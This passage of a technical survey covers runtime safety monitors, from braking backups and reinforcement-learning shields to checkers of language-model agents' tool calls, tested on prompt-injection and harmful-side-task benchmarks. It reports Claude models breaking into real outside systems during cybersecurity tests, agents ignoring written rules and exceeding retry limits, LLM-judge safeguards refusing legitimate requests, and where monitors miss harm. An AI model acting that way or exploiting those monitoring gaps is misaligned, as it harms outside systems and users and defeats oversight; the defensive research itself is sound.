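With $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), $T = 0.1$ s, $a = 3$ m/s², $\tau = 0.5$ s and $b = 5$ m/s², this gives $d = 2.0 + 10.2 + 41.2 \approx 53.4$ metres. If the car keeps a steady speed, the checks go as follows:

| Time | Distance to the obstacle | Program in control |
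|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 57 m | untrusted program |
| 0.1 s | 55 m | untrusted program |
| 0.2 s | 53 m | backup, which brakes |

At 20 m/s the car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and another 40 metres while braking, so it stops three metres from the obstacle. It does so whether the untrusted program failed to brake because it didn't detect the obstacle, because it crashed or for any other reason.

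The monitor must itself detect the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes an earlier design in which a conventional algorithm processes the car's laser measurements. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle is at least $kx + c$ tall, where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection of low obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at short range, which limits the speed at which the car is provably safe. In the example above, if detection is guaranteed only within 40 metres, a car that holds its speed must stay below about 62 km/h.

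In that earlier design, the only override is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues report that such caution can substantially reduce performance even when the learned program has no faults. Their new design first sends the violated constraints to the learned program and requests another action. If the new action passes the check, the car uses it; otherwise, the car stops. Their safety proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the backup always has a safe action that leads to a state where it has another, and that the car stays within the conditions for which the designers established the first two assumptions.

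The backup in the new design can also use lane boundaries that the learned program has detected, although safety standards normally prohibit this. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds.

### Computing the permitted actions in advance

A *shield* restricts an agent to actions that a program has calculated to be safe enough. It usually works one action at a time, without a separate backup program. Researchers often use shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without a shield, the agent would learn about some dangers by causing accidents.

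Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a safety property and a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $r(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of an accident from $s'$ onwards, the risk of the action is

$$\mathit{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; r(s')$$

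The shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold the designer chooses. Suppose a robot could walk along the edge of a pit, with a 10% chance of falling in and a 0.5% risk later if it doesn't fall. The total risk is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.1045$, or 10.45%, so a shield with a threshold of 1% forbids this action. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky action.

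A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the action if it is forbidden. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the replacements may bias what the agent learns.

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent could slip into lava. With a shield set to a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, it also learned to reach the goal but kept having accidents. In the second, an opponent could catch the agent, and only the shielded agent learned to avoid it reliably. Here the shield improved performance as well as safety, because the agent didn't have to learn how to escape. The method currently works only for small state spaces, since the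 program must list every state.

### Safety gained and performance lost

Safety is more expensive when risky behaviour pays well. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Their shield starts without knowing the probabilities, estimates them during training and permits actions with up to a 5% risk over a fixed number of future steps. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

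| Shield | Steps considered | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| estimated probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| estimated probabilities | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| estimated probabilities | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| estimated probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| estimated probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| true probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |

With the true probabilities, the shield achieves about the same safety as the estimated version at 100 steps, but more than twice the reward. About half of the reward that the estimated version loses is therefore due to not knowing the probabilities rather than to enforcing safety.

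Looking further ahead can also make a sudden difference. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. At 100 steps, no runs were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

Caution about unknown probabilities can backfire. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show the action is safe. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, this sometimes kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route when a safer one may have existed. Brorholt and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its training steps,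 but the shield then no longer guarantees safety during training.

Permitting a small risk at every step can also add up to a large one. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. If the budget is 5% and the agent takes an action with a 2% chance of an immediate accident, the budget $y$ for the rest of the run must satisfy

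$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times y \leq 0.05$$

which leaves about 3.1%. For each unknown probability, the shield uses the worst value that fits the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that it permits exactly those strategies that are safe for every value in the allowed ranges. In their experiments, an existing shield that relied on single best estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

### When the intervention is wrong or too late

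All these guarantees apply to the model, and the real system may differ. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car slows at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, the backup still takes over at 53 metres, but the car hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. Always assuming the worst road would prevent this, but the backup would also take over much earlier on dry roads.

The monitor must also decide in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes some Simplex designs that check a planned sequence of commands during the run and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

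A monitor that intervenes may have no safe action to take. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and stopping a car isn't always safe. Suppose a monitor makes a car brake hard while a second car follows 20 metres behind, both travelling at 20 metres per second. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car travels 30 metres before it starts braking, so even if both cars brake equally hard, they collide. If the monitor was reacting to a plastic bag, it caused a needless accident.

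When an action can't be undone, the monitor has to allow or block it beforehand, using only the information available at that point. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for language-model agents that blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, after which the system can undo earlier steps, make a new plan or consult a person. If a rule requires a later step, such as a confirmation after the action, the monitor can check it only at the end of the run, when it is too late to stop an action such as sending an email. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, helps only with effects that stay inside the copy.

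On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violating runs, and 10.4% of the runs it flagged were false alarms. That share would be much higher if violations were rare. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 runs contained a violation and the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would stop about 50 correct runs and 10 bad ones, so roughly five of every six interventions would be mistakes.

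Even a correct block can leave an agent stuck. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents often keep repeating a blocked action, so their shield also suggests a permitted next step. In one set of office tasks, the open model Gemma 4 followed the written procedure in all five attempts on 51% of tasks without a shield and on 72% with this one. Three other guards, which lacked such guidance, achieved 62%, 47% and 28%. The standard error is about seven points, so the drop from 51% to 47% could be chance, but the guard that scored 28% clearly made compliance worse.

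## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

The office agents that kept repeating blocked actions work through *tool calls*. A tool call is a language-model agent's request to run a function, such as one that sends an email, deletes a file or pays a bill. The model writes the function's name and arguments, other software runs the function, and the model receives the result before it writes the next call.

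A runtime monitor can check an agent's tool calls because each one is an event with a name, arguments and a place in the trace. The model's reasoning is harder to check because it lacks this structure and nobody can state precisely which reasoning would be correct. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) add in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that reasoning affects external systems only through the calls it leads to. Their monitor, ContrAgent, needs no access to the model, so an operator can switch models without changing the rules.

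Checking tool calls still requires assumptions about which systems they affect. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

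In an isolated test, uploading such a package may be part of the task, so a rule that allows it is sound only while the test stays isolated. A monitor could check that assumption, for example by flagging any connection to an address outside the test network, much as the cruise control monitor checks assumptions about the driver.

### Harm that no single call shows

Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the lookup shows earlier payments to the same account. In the harmful run, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears nowhere else. The last call looks the same in both runs, so a rule about that call alone, such as a limit on the amount, can't distinguish them.

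Harm can also come from a step that never happens. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to find moving objects. The agent skips the validation, and every call it does make is valid. The final output even passes a format check, but it may show a pedestrian as part of the background. The missing rule has the same shape as the hospital's dosing rule, with a variable that links two events:

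$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall x.\;\big(\mathit{use}(x) \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{validate}(x)\big)$$

Two existing tools focus more on individual calls. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, checks each call against permissions for tools and their arguments. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, evaluates a rule when the agent proposes a particular kind of call. Anand and colleagues report that AgentSpec's rules can read earlier calls and their results, but Li and colleagues argue that it cannot track details such as the identity of a file from several steps earlier.

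Progent's limits are clearer. In one set of office tasks, an agent may install software only after certain checks, so the install call should be blocked until those checks are done. A language model can rewrite Progent's rules during a run, but Anand and colleagues saw a call change from blocked to allowed only once across all runs of these tasks.

Li and colleagues compared both tools with their monitor VIGIL and with a language model that judged whole runs. They used VIGIL's 152 test runs, whose violations mostly depend on order or on values passed between steps:

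| Checker | Violating runs detected (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

AgentSpec missed more than half of the violations, and Progent missed almost half. Progent also flagged most of the harmless runs, because its permission lists rarely included every safe command.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what agents read, the difference nearly disappears. VIGIL detected 99.3% of the violations, AgentSpec 96.7% and Progent 95.0%. According to Li and colleagues, this is because most of these violations are visible in a single call. That seems to conflict with the banking example, which also comes from AgentDojo. The likely explanation is that a policy written for one task can specify the permitted account in advance, so a single-call rule is enough.

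### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Writing a policy for every task takes a lot of work, so Kekatos and colleagues tested how far five general rules would go. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm
- committing money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing a configuration

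For destructive actions, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall a.\;\big(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big)$$

The experiments replayed recorded runs instead of running agents. Besides AgentDojo, they used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. MonPoly produced the STAC verdicts. VeriMon and DejaVu, an independently built monitor, flagged exactly the same number of chains, so the results are unlikely to reflect a bug in one tool.

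| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | (no harmless runs in the set) |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, office workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o and count only the 1,931 attacks that succeeded. There were only 123 harmless runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Across 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

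In banking, the rules flagged 19 of 24 harmless runs, which makes them nearly useless as a filter. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls.

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7% a rule fired only at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired at all. In STAC's attack chains the harm comes at the last step, and only 11.8% of the chains triggered an earlier alarm. An alarm at the last call can still prevent the harm if the monitor checks each call before it runs and can block it, but not if the monitor only reports. Some of the early alarms may be coincidental, because the rules also flag legitimate payments and emails that come before the attack.

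### Why missing approvals cause false alarms

The five rules are supposed to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The rule "every payment needs an approval" therefore flags every payment. A simple list of keywords would give the same verdicts. Detection and false alarms rise together because attackers want the banking agent to make payments, which is also its normal job.

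STAC has conversations with several user messages, but Kekatos and colleagues found permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 chains. Neither STAC nor the other dataset records when events happened, so they had to test the 24-hour consent rule on a log written by hand. They also tested a rule this way that allows at most two operations of a device within six hours, and MonPoly correctly flagged the third operation.

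Approvals do occur in the records of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents instructed to get the customer's confirmation before making any change. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer explicitly gives permission before the agent changes something. General rules would probably work better on such runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would detect.

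More specific rules help even without approvals. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient's account has not appeared in earlier account data:

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall p.\;\big(\mathit{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{known}(p)\big)$$

On the banking runs, this change cut the share of harmless runs flagged by the payment rule from 44% (11 of 25) to 24% (6 of 25). The share of successful attacks it flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because the new rule only adds a condition for raising an alarm. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients made a smaller difference, reducing false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

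If an attacker can influence the records that such a rule relies on, the monitor's verdicts may be wrong.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve facts about each event, including its time, its source, any approval and the state before and after it. The software that runs the tools has access to these facts, so recording them should take little effort. They stress that an approval field stays empty unless the benchmark also gives someone a chance to approve.

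### Running a command on trial

A coding agent's tool calls are harder to interpret than a bank transfer, because a single call may run a script that reads and writes hundreds of files. VIGIL missed one violation because the relevant steps happened inside a script and never appeared as tool calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) therefore determines what a command does by doing a trial run.

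In their example, a company keeps its inventory in a sensitive file. The agent may read this file and may upload harmless status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must stay inside the company. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Report's label when the command starts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| upload the report | public | allow |
| copy the inventory over the report | public | allow, and relabel the report as sensitive |
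| upload the report | sensitive | deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so no rule about the command's text could allow one and deny the other. Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It puts a temporary layer over the file system, so that any changes go to a scratch area and leave the real files alone.
2. It runs the command and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. A local program holds back outgoing network requests.
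3. It translates the system calls into a few abstract actions, such as "copy the inventory to the report".
4. The policy monitor checks these actions and updates the labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The labels form a scale, in this case public, internal, sensitive and secret. Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of file $f$, and let $T$ be the highest label of anything the agent itself has read. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are

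$$\begin{aligned}
\text{copy } f \text{ to } g: &\quad \sigma(g) \leftarrow \sigma(f) \\
\text{combine } f_1 \text{ and } f_2 \text{ into } g: &\quad \sigma(g) \leftarrow \max\big(\sigma(f_1), \sigma(f_2)\big) \\
\text{read } f: &\quad T \leftarrow \max\big(T, \sigma(f)\big) \\
\text{write to } g: &\quad \sigma(g) \leftarrow \max\big(\sigma(g), T\big)
\end{aligned}$$

If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, both copies get the label. One rule against uploading sensitive files is therefore enough, however many times the agent copies the data. Copying leaves $T$ unchanged because the file's contents never reach the model.

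System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second. This is cautious but sometimes wrong. For example, a search through a whole disk opens every file on it, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

Like an edit automaton, Tether can't hold back a message whose reply the program needs, so it checks each network request when the program makes it, then forwards or drops it. If the same command later breaks a rule, Tether can still discard only that command's file changes.

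### What Tether's results and proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

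Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested changes to protected files, such as the list of user accounts. Another 17 were for reading secret or sensitive files, often through a broad search, and 7 were for contacting undeclared outside sites. A user might be glad to be warned about a change to the account list, so some of these alarms count as errors only because the run as a whole was harmless.

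For comparison, Sistla and colleagues gave the same runs to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews each command. With its default rules, Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it also received Tether's policy as text, it blocked 89.2% and 3.5%, respectively. This false-alarm rate was lower than Tether's 4.7% over both benchmarks, but Auto Mode missed 37 of the 344 harmful runs, while Tether missed none.

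These results cover only runs in which every action happens in the foreground and is of a kind that Tether models. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy over several rounds of testing on benchmark runs, so the percentages may be too favourable for new tasks.

Many runs fall outside this scope. Among those that Sistla and colleagues could replay, 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs required a judgement about content, for example whether an edit to a permitted program file was malicious. Most of the others involved background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't follow in detail. A stricter policy that forbids both would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of the runs, respectively, but it would also forbid legitimate uses.

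The policy language is part of Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language and show that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, that rule order doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. Others apply to the 24-rule policy from the tests and hold for action sequences of any length. They show, for example, that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any, and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

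All these proofs cover abstract actions but not the step that infers those actions from system calls. If that step missed a copy, a file's label would be too low and the proof would apply to the wrong labels. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the inference on randomly generated workflows whose data flows they knew in advance. The proofs also depend on the operating system, the recording of system calls and the Lean compiler working correctly, a gap similar to the one in VeriMon's proof.

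### What other checkers specify and when they intervene

Tether's rules concern where data may go, while several other checkers specify how an agent should carry out a task. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) introduce AgentLTL, and Xiao and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a probabilistic monitor.

| Checker | What people specify | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | the order of steps and the values they pass on | before a forbidden call, or at the end of the run if a required step is missing |
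| AgentLTL | the order, number and arguments of calls | before a call, with a warning or by ending the run |
| MENTOR | the order of calls, the permitted arguments and the duties to complete | before a call, and when the agent tries to finish |
| ContrAgent | what the agent must do if its surroundings meet stated conditions | before a call, and before a result reaches the agent |
| ProbGuard | how much risk is acceptable | when the estimated future risk reaches that level |

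ProbGuard uses a learned model of the agent's behaviour to estimate the risk that the agent will break a rule. It can therefore intervene before that happens, but it may stop a run that would have ended well. Its estimates also depend on the agent continuing to behave as the model predicts.

The tests of VIGIL measured how many violations it detected, not whether agents still finished their work. Elkoussy and Perez measured both. Each of their rules $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a run's compliance is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules it satisfies:

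$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\kappa_i \text{ violated}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The experiment tested two ways of enforcing the same rules on seven models. *Block-and-warn* stops a forbidden call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools so that every correct answer could be calculated from the calls.

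Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of correct answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Soft-block was less reliable. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compliance was 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with block-and-warn and 0.53 with soft-block, because soft-block ends the run and the agent can't correct its mistake. Two models that already complied fairly well did slightly worse with block-and-warn. Elkoussy and Perez caution that stopping in the middle of a real transaction could leave a system in an inconsistent state.

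MENTOR adds advice to its blocks. One of its travel rules forbids booking a trip from $x$ to $y$ until the agent has checked the distance:

$$\neg\mathit{booked}(x,y) \;\mathsf{W}\; \mathit{checked}(x,y)$$

The operator $\mathsf{W}$ ("weak until") works like $\mathsf{U}$ but doesn't require the distance check to happen. An agent could satisfy this rule by booking nothing, so another formula requires that a booking eventually succeed. If the agent tries to finish without one, MENTOR blocks the attempt and suggests a call that would make progress.

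In one test, a user asks for a business-class seat that the company's rules don't permit. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it offered no alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy class.

Anand and colleagues measured how often all five attempts at a task followed the written procedure. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only from 23% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

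ContrAgent's results show most clearly what accurate rules can achieve. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedure permits and some of which it forbids. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
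| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Both methods that relied on a language model's judgement refused many legitimate requests. ContrAgent refused almost none, and it blocked the same share of forbidden tasks when the agent used a weaker model. For the method that included the procedure in the prompt, safety fell from 94% to 45% with the weaker model.

However, Xiao and colleagues built the rules from the benchmark's own structured list of conditions for each task, a better source than the manual that most organisations have to rely on.

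### Turning written policies into rules

Few people who write office manuals know temporal logic, so VIGIL, MENTOR and ContrAgent use language models to draft the rules. Checks during a run are then mostly deterministic, but a mistranslated rule produces the same wrong verdict every time.

MENTOR's translation uses three language-model agents:

1. A translator turns the manual into formulas.
2. An evaluator, working from the same manual, writes sample runs and labels each one as compliant or not.
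3. An ordinary program checks the formulas against these labels and reports any disagreement.
4. The translator corrects the formulas or disputes the label, and an orchestrator settles what remains.

Agreement between the formulas and the labels is some evidence that the translation is right. But the translator and the evaluator may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the formulas and labels would then agree despite the error. Anand and colleagues say that the loop does not guarantee correctness, and found that compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation. As a different safeguard, ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review.

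The evidence on how often translation goes wrong is mostly indirect. VIGIL still raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs, which Li and colleagues attribute to rules that the language model had translated too broadly or with the wrong temporal form. For example, one policy restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. When Li and colleagues removed the structured intermediate form that guides the translation, the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 90.3% and the false alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 12.5%.

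A monitor must also map tool names to kinds of action, because it can't apply a rule about destructive actions without identifying which tools are destructive. Kekatos and colleagues classified 54 tools by keywords in the tools' names. For 47 of them, the results exactly matched the labels that the researchers had assigned by hand.

An earlier version of their list included "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "Slack" contains the same letters, the monitor counted every call to invite someone to Slack or remove them from it as an approval, and did not flag the risky actions that followed. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Using the hand-assigned labels would have raised it to 79.9%, but would also have increased false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%.

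Sometimes an agent's instructions are themselves at fault. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used published instructions for agents from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. To avoid real damage, they replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only recorded the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them.

Some agents ignored a clear rule. For example, Databricks' instructions say to stop if a command-line program is missing or too old, but one agent carried on after the version check failed. Other problems came from gaps in the instructions. NVIDIA's instructions, for instance, set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after each failure. A faithful translation of those instructions would have contained no limit either, so only a rule from another source could detect the problem.

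Written rules can also be stricter than necessary. Xiao and colleagues checked customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against 37 rules from its policy documents. In 97% to 99% of the runs where Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor that enforced this rule would interrupt nearly every successful run, probably with little benefit to the customer. Someone therefore has to decide which rules in a manual justify an interruption before a monitor enforces them.

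### Harm that depends on what a text means

Rules about tools, arguments and call order do little to check the content of an email. An agent may send a polite refusal or a cruel insult with the same tool call to the same recipient. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are harmful because of a text's content or because the agent wrongly trusts or filters information. Their rules can flag such a case only if they happen to flag the act of sending.

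R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled agent records, contains many cases of this kind, such as bad advice and leaked private information. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that R-Judge marks the limit of what rules about the structure of a run can detect.

ContrAgent did far better on the same records. It detected 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe, so the limit is higher than the five rules suggest. One reason may be that ContrAgent's rules can also search the model's input and output for patterns of words. Another is that Xiao and colleagues derived the rules from R-Judge's list of risk types, so the same rules might do worse on records with different risks. They say that the cases ContrAgent missed depend on meaning.

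Elkoussy and Perez tried to check one aspect of an answer's content with a formal rule. Every file path, number or identifier in the agent's final answer must have appeared in a tool's result:

$$\forall e \in \mathit{entities}(\mathit{answer}).\;\; e \in \mathit{entities}(\mathit{results})$$

The rule can expose an agent that answers from memory instead of looking things up. But an answer that mentions no entities satisfies it, so every refusal passes. An answer can also pass if it combines correct names into a false statement. In tests on questions about program code, the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers, while a language model that checked every claim against the tool results accepted only 6.4%.

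Some attacks do harm without a forbidden tool call. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's attacks with ContrAgent, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed contained no malicious tool call. In some, the planted text distracted the agent from its task, and in others it changed what the agent told the user. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language-model classifier that turns judgements about content into abstract actions. A formal policy could then require, for example, that no email the classifier labels as threatening leaves the company. The guarantee would hold only for threats that the classifier recognised.
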